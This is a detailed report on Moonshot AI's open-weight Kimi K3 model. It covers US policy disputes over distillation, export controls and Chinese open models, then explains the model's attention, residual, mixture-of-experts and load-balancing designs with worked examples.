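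Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had access to more of them in Thailand, possibly for training. US export controls bar the sale of such chips to China. Acquiring the servers and having access to chips in Thailand could have different legal consequences, because a rule about where a chip may go does not automatically cover a company that uses one abroad over the internet. The denial that Reuters reports concerns distillation, not the chips.

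In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Moonshot was not among them, and the department did not allege in the rule that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) notes that one of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, but that does not show that Moonshot used the subsidiary's chips.

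### Industry's defense of open models

The accusations led to talk in Washington of a national emergency declaration against transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on the models in government systems, disclosure rules and warning letters. In July, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. They wanted American developers to be able to keep using open models that anyone can already download, subject to "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, according to Just Security.

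Some signatories had money at stake. By late August, Amazon and Google were negotiating to sell K3, and many smaller firms build products on cheap open models. OpenAI's support is harder to explain that way, since K3 competes with its models.

Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security supports the tests but regards Anthropic's position on distillation as an indirect way to remove its main open competitors. Anthropic is also the alleged victim of the distillation, and its commercial interest does not make the complaint false.

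Just Security suggests that a company alleging theft file a complaint with the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That would require evidence, which the public accusations lack. The commission also might not be able to block downloaded weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its power over imported "articles" covers material things, not data sent electronically.

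### The House report and the rules in force

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the most detailed case for restrictions. They had opened their investigation in April, before K3 existed, and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as case studies.

The chairmen worry most that American companies are adopting Chinese models faster than anyone can keep track of them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than trivial ways. Replacing one of them could take up to six months, though the company could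 move most other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, which makes their use the hardest kind to reach under Interconnected's argument.

The chairmen see licenses like K3's as a sign that Chinese developers are starting to charge users who came to depend on their free models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and warns that depending on a model can become expensive even if it was cheap to adopt. For K3, this applies mainly to hosts. A company like DoorDash can run its own copy for free and would notice a change only through its host's prices or the terms of a later model. The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.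 Such a restriction could stop future releases but not remove copies of K3 already on American servers.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers. They would also bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to keep ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

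The government can set conditions for its suppliers, so it could ban the use of K3 in federal contract work whether or not a contractor has an agreement with Moonshot. A contractor might then have to stop running K3 on its own servers for that work, even though the license allows this use for free. For companies that sell to the government, this is a more direct risk than sanctions on Moonshot.

The recommendations are not law, but the Department of Homeland Security has already adopted a similar rule for another developer. It ordered federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. The order is dated July 24, but the government published it on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The order does not apply to Moonshot, but a matching one for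 Moonshot could cover Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5.

Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the accused model developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a general policy against it. Moonshot appears to have avoided both sanctions and the Entity List through early December. American companies could still download K3 and host it under its license.

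Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, which lets others run that model independently too, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot released it under the K3 License. A host with a K3 agreement should also check whether that agreement covers the new model.

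## How the model handles long inputs and deep layer stacks

Two parts of Kimi K3's design control how information moves through it. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) carries information from earlier tokens to later ones with a fixed amount of computation per token, and Attention Residuals carry it from earlier layers to later ones. Moonshot AI first tried both on a much smaller model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA with a model of 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them activated. K3 has nearly 60 times as many parameters in total.

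### Why full attention gets expensive

Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the input's length, quadrupling when the length doubles. Over K3's full context window, one attention head in one layer would make about 550 billion comparisons.

Storing the keys and values also takes memory. They form the KV cache, which the software rereads in full for each token it generates.

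Both problems come from the softmax, the function that turns match scores into weights. For a query q, the softmax weight on an earlier value vᵢ with key kᵢ is exp(q·kᵢ) divided by the sum of all such exponentials. Each exponential combines the query with a key, so the software can't finish any part of the calculation before the query arrives.

### Replacing the cache with a matrix

Linear attention drops the exponential and the division. The output becomes the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens, which equals qᵀS, where S is the sum of the matrices kᵢvᵢᵀ. Row a, column b of each matrix holds the key's a-th number times the value's b-th number. S doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can add each token's matrix to a running total and discard the key and value.

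Keys and values in K3's KDA layers have 128 numbers each, so S has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text is. SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, estimates that one KDA step takes about 7 × 128² operations per head, or 115,000. By the same count, a full-attention head with keys and values of that length needs about 540 million operations for the last token in the window. KDA needs fewer operations per token than full attention once the text is longer than about 220 tokens.

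However, S mixes the values it stores. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be at right angles to one another. With more keys, some overlap, and a query for one value also returns parts of others. Simple addition never removes old values, so if a program sets x to 3 and later to 7, both values stay in the matrix under nearly the same key, and a query for x returns a blend.

### Correcting and forgetting

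DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention, deals with the second problem by correcting the matrix instead of just adding to it. Before writing, it computes kᵀS, the value S currently returns for the new key, and subtracts this from the new value. It then writes only the difference, multiplied by a write strength β. When β is 1, the 7 replaces the 3. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value S returns for the key and the new value.

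DeltaNet keeps an association until a similar key overwrites it. Gated DeltaNet adds a retention factor α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix at every token, so old content fades. KDA gives each of the 128 rows its own factor. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the factors are equal, and it still has only one β for the entire correction.

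Each row of S corresponds to one of the 128 numbers in a key, called key channels. Queries read S along the same channels, so fading a row weakens whatever earlier tokens stored there. The model computes a new set of factors from every token, starting from a learned default for each row. A row whose factors stay near 1 can keep its contents through a long document, while a row with much smaller factors loses nearly everything within a few tokens.

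The full update is:

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the old matrix by its retention factor. The bracketed term, where I is the identity matrix, removes a share β of what the new key retrieves. The last term writes the new key-value pair. KDA applies the retention factors before the correction, and the order affects the result because each row has its own factor.

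A small example uses a matrix with two rows and two columns instead of 128. The retention factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the key is (0.6, 0.8), the new value is (1.4, 8) and β is 0.5.

| Step | Row 1 of S | Row 2 of S | What the key retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old matrix | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (6, 8) |
| After fading | (9, 0) | (0, 5) | (5.4, 4) |
| After correcting | (7.8, 1.2) | (−1.6, 6.6) | (3.4, 6) |

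After fading, the key retrieves (5.4, 4). Subtracting this from the new value gives (−4, 4), and half of that is (−2, 2). KDA adds 0.6 times (−2, 2) to the first row and 0.8 times (−2, 2) to the second. The key now retrieves (3.4, 6), halfway between (5.4, 4) and the new value.

A short convolution first mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it, which captures very local patterns with little compute. The layer then scales every query and key to length 1, so a long key cannot make these updates overcorrect.

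*Kimi Linear* tested the update on three artificial tasks: repeating random tokens in reverse, recalling the values paired with several keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks, where the last item added is the first removed. The models had two layers, and the inputs ran from 256 to 2,048 tokens. KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps, according to codepointer. Mamba2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed all three. The results support both the correction and the separate factors, but tests of such small models on such short inputs are weak evidence of how well the update would work on a million-token codebase.

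### Keeping the decay within range

A GPU does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that only multiply matrices. According to codepointer, they perform about 990 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's H100, compared with 67 trillion for the general-purpose cores. Updating S one token at a time would leave them idle. So when K3 reads a prompt, its FlashKDA software processes 16 tokens together, using matrix multiplication to compute their effects on one another, and updates S once per group. A full context window takes 65,536 sequential steps instead of more than a million. The result is the same apart from rounding. In Tim Rots's independent reimplementation of K3 (2026), the two methods differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic.

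Fading complicates the matrix products because each channel of what token j wrote fades before token t reads it. The combined fading factor for a channel is the ratio Γₜ/Γⱼ, where Γ is the running product of the channel's factors since the start of the group. To handle every pair of tokens in one multiplication, the software multiplies the queries by Γₜ and the keys by 1/Γⱼ. The ratio never exceeds 1, but 1/Γⱼ alone can be very large.

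In Kimi Linear, a retention factor could come arbitrarily close to zero. If a channel kept a thousandth of its content at each token, 1/Γ would reach 10³⁹ after 13 tokens. BF16, the 16-bit number format that the Tensor Cores use here, goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Kimi Linear avoided the overflow by calculating the decay separately for every pair of tokens inside a 16-token group. Those calculations could not run on Tensor Cores and became the bottleneck.

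Moonshot removed the problem in K3 by changing the formula for the factors. The logarithm of each factor is now −5 times a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1, so each factor stays between e⁻⁵ (about 0.0067) and 1. Over 16 tokens, 1/Γ stays below e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which BF16 can represent. The margin is fairly small, since 1/Γ would reach e⁹⁰ and overflow after 18 tokens at the lowest factor.

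With the bound in place, the slow path is unnecessary and every group runs on Tensor Cores. Diogenes puts the gain in hardware utilization at an order of magnitude, close to the 15-fold difference between the H100's two kinds of core. The gain applies only to the calculations that used to take the slow path, so the model as a whole speeds up by much less. It helps in training and in processing prompts, but not in generating text, because the model generates tokens one at a time and there is no group to process.

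The bound restricts the model very little. A channel can no longer lose all its content in one token, but it can still drop to 0.67% of that content after one token and 0.0045% after two.

### Why 24 layers keep full attention

A matrix of fixed size cannot hold every token of a long text exactly. If an agent needs a file path from 600,000 tokens ago, later writes to the matrix may have blurred it. Moonshot therefore follows every three KDA layers with one layer of full attention. Its configuration file lists the full-attention layers as 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus layer 93, so the stack ends with two in a row.

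The ratio comes from an experiment in *Kimi Linear* with 16-layer models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 15 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| None, all full attention | 5.77 |

The difference between three KDA layers and one is negligible, so the main reason to use three is that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Moonshot trained these models on 4,096 tokens at a time, so the best ratio for exact recall at a million tokens could be different. Moonshot has not published a comparable test at K3's size.

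The full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced. An MLA layer stores one compressed vector per token, shared by all heads, and rebuilds the heads' keys and values from it. This makes the cache much smaller, but the cache and the computation per token still grow with the length of the text, so K3's total attention computation grows with the square of that length. Using 24 such layers instead of 93 reduces this computation and shrinks the growing part of the cache by a factor of 3.9.

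Moonshot advertises decoding up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens. This figure is higher than 3.9 probably because a smaller cache leaves memory for more simultaneous requests. *Kimi Linear* gives the same explanation for part of its own speedup. The 48-billion-parameter model also read a million-token prompt 2.9 times as fast as a version with only full attention, but the two were almost equally fast between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

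K3 uses a "gated" version of MLA. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Trained models often put it on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, so the head can contribute almost nothing. KDA layers have such a gate too. In *Kimi Linear*, removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67, while replacing its sigmoid with swish, another common function, raised perplexity to 5.81. Neither result measures how much the gate helps K3's MLA layers.

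SemiAnalysis questioned the choice of MLA because its compression saves work when a model generates output but adds work when it processes input. Coding agents take in far more text than they generate. In the traces SemiAnalysis collected, the median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis expected Moonshot to replace MLA in a future model such as K4, but the change came sooner, in K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the 24 layers that had used MLA, with a learned index that selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers.

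### Token order without position encoding

Attention by itself weights earlier tokens by how well their keys match the current query, regardless of the tokens' order. Most language models add position information by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on position, a method called RoPE. K3 has no position encoding in any layer. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omitted it entirely.

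KDA supplies the order instead. It processes tokens in sequence, and each token's contribution to the matrix fades as later tokens are processed. The 128 separate factors give each head many time scales, much as RoPE rotates different pairs of numbers at different speeds. The first three layers of K3 are KDA, so the vectors already contain information about order when they reach the first MLA layer.

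*Kimi Linear* compared the design with an otherwise identical model that had RoPE in its MLA layers. The two did about equally well on short texts. On long-context tests at 128,000 tokens, the version without RoPE averaged 54.5 and the version with it averaged 51.8. The paper's explanation is that RoPE made the full-attention layers, which are meant to find distant tokens, favor nearby ones too strongly. Leaving out RoPE also makes it simpler to lengthen the context window during training, because there are no rotation speeds to adjust.

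The configuration file gives the MLA layers a "rope" dimension of 64, which can mislead developers. The name is left over from DeepSeek's design, and a separate setting turns the rotation off.

### Evidence from long inputs

In the same 128,000-token tests, a model with only full attention averaged 52.2 and a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2. Kimi Linear had a higher average than both, but lost to full attention on two of the tests, LongBench V2 and Frames. Moonshot trained all three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, so the comparison is a fair test of the attention design and better evidence for it than any of K3's scores.

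BrowseComp, which tests a model's ability to search the web for hard-to-find facts, is the closest thing to a test of K3 at full context length. K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the context after it passed 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the context could grow to the full million tokens. codepointer regards this as a direct test of the attention design. The result suggests that K3 can handle very long raw contexts, but the longer context did not improve the score, and the 24 full-attention layers may have done much of the exact retrieval. Without a version of K3 that uses only full attention for comparison, nobody can isolate KDA's contribution.

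*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit on how KDA's update rule can track state. State tracking means following a situation through many changes, such as the positions of cups as someone swaps them. A memory could track the day of the week, for example, by rotating a vector a seventh of a circle each day, so that it returns to its starting point after seven days. The paper proves that a single update cannot rotate the memory this way if the retention factors are never negative, as in KDA. K3's factors are all above 0.0067, so the limit applies to each of its KDA layers.

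The proposed remedy lets the factors run from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A negative factor reflects the memory along one axis, a β of 2 reflects it in another direction, and the two reflections together make a rotation. On tasks of this kind, the modified layer performed best on sequences longer than those in its training, and it ran at 96–97% of KDA's speed. In ordinary language modeling, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it did about as well as standard KDA, so the limit seems to matter little for everyday text. K3 can also get around the limit by combining several layers or by writing intermediate steps into its reasoning.

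Other developers have adopted KDA, among them Upstage, inclusionAI and Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3-Flash also combines it with full-attention layers.

### Attention Residuals

In most transformers, each layer adds its output to the vector (list of numbers) it received and passes the sum on. Layer 90 receives the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the 89 layers before it, each with a weight of one. These additive links, called residual connections, made very deep networks trainable because the training signal can reach early layers without passing through every layer in between.

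The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) describes three drawbacks of adding each layer's output to a running sum. A layer can't pick out one earlier output from the sum. Information that the addition has blurred is lost to all later layers. The sum also grows with depth, so late layers have to learn ever larger outputs to have any effect, which can destabilize training.

Moonshot's alternative applies attention across layers instead of tokens. Each layer has a learned query w, which it compares with the outputs of the earlier layers. A softmax turns the matches into weights αᵢ, and the layer's input is the weighted average:

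h = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(w · norm(vᵢ))

Here v₀ is the token's initial vector and the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers. If three outputs have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The norm function brings all outputs to a similar size before the comparison, so that large ones don't get the highest weights just because of their size. The query is the same for every token once training ends, but the weights still vary because the outputs differ from token to token. Training starts with all queries at zero, which gives every earlier output the same weight.

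The paper treats the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer as separate layers, each with its own query. K3 has 186 layers by this count. The queries and scaling numbers add fewer than 3 million parameters, which is negligible for a model of this size.

Storing the layers' outputs is the harder problem. With L layers and vectors of d numbers, the model must keep L × d numbers per token. In small training runs this takes no extra memory, because training needs those outputs anyway. But a model like K3 is spread over many GPUs, each holding some of the layers, and every layer's output would have to be sent to all the GPUs that hold later layers.

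K3 therefore uses a block version of Attention Residuals. Layers within a block add up their outputs as in ordinary residual connections, and attention is applied to the block totals. According to Rots, K3's 93 transformer layers form eight blocks, seven of 12 layers and a last one of nine. A layer near the end weighs nine sources: the token's initial vector, the totals of seven finished blocks and the partial sum of its own block. Full Attention Residuals would give it more than 180 sources. Storage and traffic fall from O(Ld) to O(Nd), where N is the number of blocks.

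*Attention Residuals* reports that plain residuals need 1.25 times as much training computation as the block version to reach the same loss. The experiments used models with up to 528 million activated parameters. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 with plain residuals, 1.693 with blocks and 1.692 with the full version, so grouping the layers kept almost all of the gain.

The paper also reports results for the method on the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 53.5 to 57.1. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose by about one point, and the MMLU-Pro score did not change. This pattern fits the idea that multi-step problems benefit most from giving late layers access to early results, though a single pair of training runs can't rule out chance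 on any one test.

The improvement comes from weights that depend on the token. In another experiment, giving every layer access to all earlier outputs with fixed learned weights, as an older method called DenseFormer does, brought no gain over plain residuals. Computing the query from the current token worked slightly better than the chosen design, but Moonshot rejected it because it would add a large matrix to each layer and slow down generation.

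In its launch material, Moonshot claims about 25% higher training efficiency for less than 2% extra overhead. In the paper, however, the 2% limit applies to the added delay when the model runs. When training is split into stages across GPUs, the overhead is up to 4%, which brings the net training gain closer to 20%.

The gain is less certain to carry over to K3 in full. The 48-billion-parameter model had blocks of six layers by the paper's count, while K3's have 24. In a small model with 32 such layers, blocks of 16 lost more than half of the full version's advantage, though that left only two blocks. The paper recommends about eight blocks at any depth, and K3 follows that advice but is deeper than any model in the published experiments. Moonshot AI gives only a combined efficiency figure for K3's changes in architecture, training methods and data.

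The method may also have influenced K3's depth and width. In the paper's experiments with a fixed training budget, the best model with Attention Residuals was deeper and narrower than the best model with plain residuals. K3 similarly has more layers than K2, but the vectors passed between them are no wider. The paper cautions against treating its result as a design recommendation, since a deeper model takes longer to produce each token.

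A later model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also uses the block version, with only four transformer layers per block. Its developers found that a simple implementation of the full version tripled the memory used for saved results during training. They avoided this by recalculating the attention outputs when needed.

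## How 896 experts were kept stable and evenly used

Kimi K3 has more than twice as many routed experts per layer as K2. At this scale, values grew too large as they passed through the experts, and a few experts tended to receive most of the tokens. Moonshot solved both problems with an expert layer called Stable LatentMoE.

### Inside a Stable LatentMoE layer

The basic design comes from *LatentMoE* (2026), which proposed it to get more accuracy from a given amount of computation. The routed experts work on a compressed ("latent") copy of each token's vector, which makes each expert smaller, so the model can have more of them. Raschka finds essentially the same layer in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

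K3 processes a token's vector x as follows:

1. The router scores all 896 experts from the full 7,168 numbers in x and selects 16.
2. A matrix W↓ projects x down to 3,584 numbers.
3. Each selected expert Eᵢ turns the shorter vector into another of the same length.
4. The layer adds up the 16 results, each multiplied by a weight pᵢ from the router.
5. It normalizes the sum, and a second matrix W↑ projects it back to 7,168 numbers.
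6. Two shared experts, S₁ and S₂, process the full x, and the layer adds their outputs to the result.

In one line, with the sum running over the selected experts:

y = S₁(x) + S₂(x) + W↑ RMSNorm(Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(W↓x))

Accounts of K3 differ on the first step. According to codepointer, the layer shrinks the vector before the router runs, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) also places the routing inside the smaller space. The code suggests otherwise. *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support*, the guide from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program that runs K3, specifies that routing uses the full vector and only the experts use the reduced one. Rots built the router the same way and got an activated parameter count within 0.1% of Moonshot's. A half-width router would have saved only 3 million of the layer's roughly 30 billion parameters.

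The shared experts perform computation that nearly every token needs. Without them, many of the 896 routed experts would have to learn the same computation, because a token is processed only by the routed experts it is sent to.

Halving the width halves the size of each routed expert. At full width, K3's routed experts would have 5.4 trillion parameters in total. The two projection matrices add about 51 million parameters per layer, about the size of one and a half experts.

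The smaller vectors also limit traffic between GPUs, because each token's vector must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts. K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts, and K3 sends 3,584 to each of 16, so both send 57,344 numbers per token. In the SemiAnalysis article *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) suggest that Moonshot chose the dimensions for this reason. They also calculate that the ratio of time spent on this traffic to time spent on the experts' arithmetic depends on only one model dimension, the experts' inner width. Moonshot raised that width from 2,048 to 3,072, which cuts the ratio by a third on the same hardware and makes the transfers easier to overlap with computation.

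### Keeping activations within bounds

Activations are the values a model computes as it runs, unlike its fixed weights. On the routed path, a token's vector goes through about four matrix multiplications in a row: the down-projection, two steps inside the expert, and the up-projection. If each one doubled the values it received, the final values would be 16 times as large.

SwiGLU, the function inside the experts of Kimi K2.5, adds to the growth. An expert first computes two vectors from its input, a gate and an "up" vector. SwiGLU combines each gate value g with the matching up value u:

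SwiGLU(g, u) = σ(g) · g · u

When g is large and positive, the sigmoid σ(g) is close to 1 and the output is about g times u. Doubling the expert's input then quadruples the output.

K3 replaces SwiGLU with SiTU-GLU, short for Sigmoid Tanh Unit GLU, which caps both factors:

SiTU-GLU(g, u) = σ(g) · 4 tanh(g/4) · 25 tanh(u/25)

Tanh stays between −1 and 1 and is almost equal to its input near zero. So 4 tanh(g/4) is nearly g when g is small but never exceeds 4 in magnitude. The other factor never exceeds 25 in magnitude, so the output stays between −100 and 100.

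| Gate g | Up u | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 10 | 39.3 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 99.9 |

The two functions are almost identical for small inputs, but in the middle row the cap already reduces the output by more than a quarter. In the last row, SiTU-GLU has flattened out, so increasing g or u further barely changes the output, and training gets almost no signal from that value. Moonshot accepted this weaker signal to prevent extreme values, which also cause trouble in low-precision arithmetic. K3's experts take their inputs in an 8-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale, so one huge number leaves the others in its group with very little precision.

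SiTU-GLU limits values only inside the expert. The expert's last matrix can enlarge them again, and so can the sum over 16 experts. Moonshot therefore normalizes the sum with RMSNorm before the up-projection. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number. After the division, (3, 4, 0, 0) and (300, 400, 0, 0) both become (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The up-projection thus receives a vector of similar size, however large the experts' outputs were. Doubling all 16 of the router's weights would double the sum, but RMSNorm would undo it, so only the proportions between the weights matter.

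Chen and colleagues write that the normalization improves the model's performance as well as its stability, but they give no figure. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* and arxiviq both go through Moonshot's report in detail, but neither cites an ablation (a test with one component removed) for either remedy.

### Why fixed steps fail with so many experts

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn the most and score even higher, while others receive almost nothing and stop improving. Uneven loads also slow training, because the other GPUs must wait for the one with the most work. Moonshot's MoonEP library evens out the work across GPUs, but it cannot send more tokens to underused experts.

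Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective. A large penalty interferes with what the model should learn, so *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2024) proposed giving each expert a bias instead. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when it selects experts, but ignores it when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the bias of each overloaded expert falls by a fixed amount γ, usually 0.001, and the bias of each underloaded expert rises by γ.

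An expert with 1% too many tokens gets the same correction as one with 50 times its fair share, which means large errors take many steps to correct. The difference between two biases can grow by at most 0.002 per step, so a difference of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to build.

Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, measured this lag in small language models with 32 experts per layer, 4 used per token. In the worst-affected layer, the router's average scores for different experts drifted 0.64 to 0.99 apart, and the gap between the biases peaked 200 to 290 steps later. Soon after the start of training, the busiest expert in that layer averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens. If the router sent every token to the same expert, that expert would get eight times its fair share in these models and 56 times in K3.

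Quadrupling γ removed most of the overload in Hernanz's models, but larger steps are riskier with more experts. An expert's fair share in K3 is 1/56 of the tokens, or 1.8%. Suppose 0.5% of all tokens are so close to selecting an expert that a single step switches them to it. The expert's load would jump by 28% of its fair share, and the next step might push it back down. In Hernanz's models, where a fair share is 12.5%, the same proportion of tokens would change the load by only 4%.

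Han and Zhong (2025) proved that the fixed-step method brings every expert close to its fair share if the step is small enough and the router's scores stay the same. In training, though, the scores keep changing. According to Hernanz, the American developer Arcee suspected that the updates oscillated near balance, so it damped them for its Trinity Large model.

### Quantile Balancing

Moonshot replaced the fixed step with Quantile Balancing, which calculates how large each bias should be. Jianlin Su, a Moonshot researcher, published the method five months before K3's weights came out. In *MoE World Tour*, Su (2026) treats balancing as an assignment problem. The goal is to assign k of n experts to each of m tokens so that the total score is as high as possible and every expert gets exactly q = mk/n tokens.

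The solution assigns each expert a bias, lower for popular experts and higher for neglected ones. With the right biases, each token can take the k experts with the highest scores after adding the bias, and the load is spread evenly across the experts.

To estimate the new biases, the router first selects experts with the current ones. It also records each token's (k+1)-th highest biased score, which is the 17th highest in K3. This score is the token's cutoff αᵢ, which an expert must exceed to be selected. The margin of expert j for token i is its score without the bias minus the cutoff, or sᵢⱼ − αᵢ. If the cutoffs stay fixed, the router selects the expert for that token when the margin plus the expert's new bias is above zero.

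Exactly q tokens should meet that condition, so Quantile Balancing sorts the expert's margins and sets the bias to the negative of the (q+1)-th largest. Adding this bias puts the q larger margins above zero, unless there are ties. The (q+1)-th largest margin is the (1 − k/n) quantile, and for K3, 98.2% of an expert's margins fall below it.

Suppose six tokens each choose one of three experts, A, B and C, so q is 2. All biases start at zero, and all six tokens choose A.

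| Token | Scores for A, B, C | Cutoff | Margins for A, B, C | Scores plus new biases | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6, −0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5, −0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 | A |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | B |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | B |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1, −0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | C |
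| 6 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1, −0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | C |

The third-largest margin is 0.2 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the new biases are −0.2, 0.1 and 0. One update changes the loads from 6, 0, 0 to 2, 2, 2. On the same scores, the older method would take about 100 updates with steps of 0.001.

A single update does not always balance the loads, because changing all the biases also moves the cutoffs. Su's full algorithm repeats the calculation several times on the same batch. In training, the method updates the biases once per step, starting from the previous step's biases. K3 also subtracts the average bias from each bias, which leaves the routing unchanged.

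The new biases apply only to the next batch. Su warns against using them on the batch they came from, since they depend on all of its tokens, including later ones the model is supposed to predict. After training, the biases stay fixed. The code repository *k3*, which adapts K3 to another training program, treats them as ordinary numbers in the weight files.

Finding the exact quantile would take a lot of computing, because a batch of one million tokens produces 896 million margins per layer, spread over many GPUs. Each GPU therefore sorts its margins into bins and counts them. arxiviq gives 1,000 bins per expert, while codepointer gives a few hundred. The GPUs add up their counts in one operation and use the totals to estimate the quantile to within the width of a bin. With 1,000 bins, they exchange 896,000 counts per layer, regardless of batch size. Su had suggested computing biases for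 smaller groups of tokens and averaging them, which is less accurate because an average of quantiles generally differs from the quantile of the whole batch.

Moonshot's report contains a proof that the method can in theory reach perfect balance, according to genaiassembling. The proof is less reassuring for real training, where the router changes between the batch that sets the biases and the batch that uses them. *Causal Routing Bias for Aux-Loss-Free MoE Training* (Chang, 2026) found that Quantile Balancing clearly helped on small models, although the worst imbalance still swung widely from step to step. Chang attributes the swings to the delay between setting and using the biases, and to random differences between batches. Those differences should matter less for K3, because larger batches give steadier estimates. Chang also tested a method that adjusts the biases within each text, which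 cut the worst imbalance by a further order of magnitude or more. The models' losses were too similar to tell which method produced the better model.

Su reports that Quantile Balancing works especially well in the first expert layer, which is often the hardest to balance, and offers little advantage where fixed steps already work. It balanced the first layer well even in a model with experts in every layer. Moonshot still gave K3's first layer an ordinary feed-forward network. The accounts of K3's report include no measured loads for K3. Neurohive reproduces an example in which the number of tokens per expert changes from 4, 3, 1, 0 to 2, 2, 2, 2, but this is an illustration with eight tokens and four experts.

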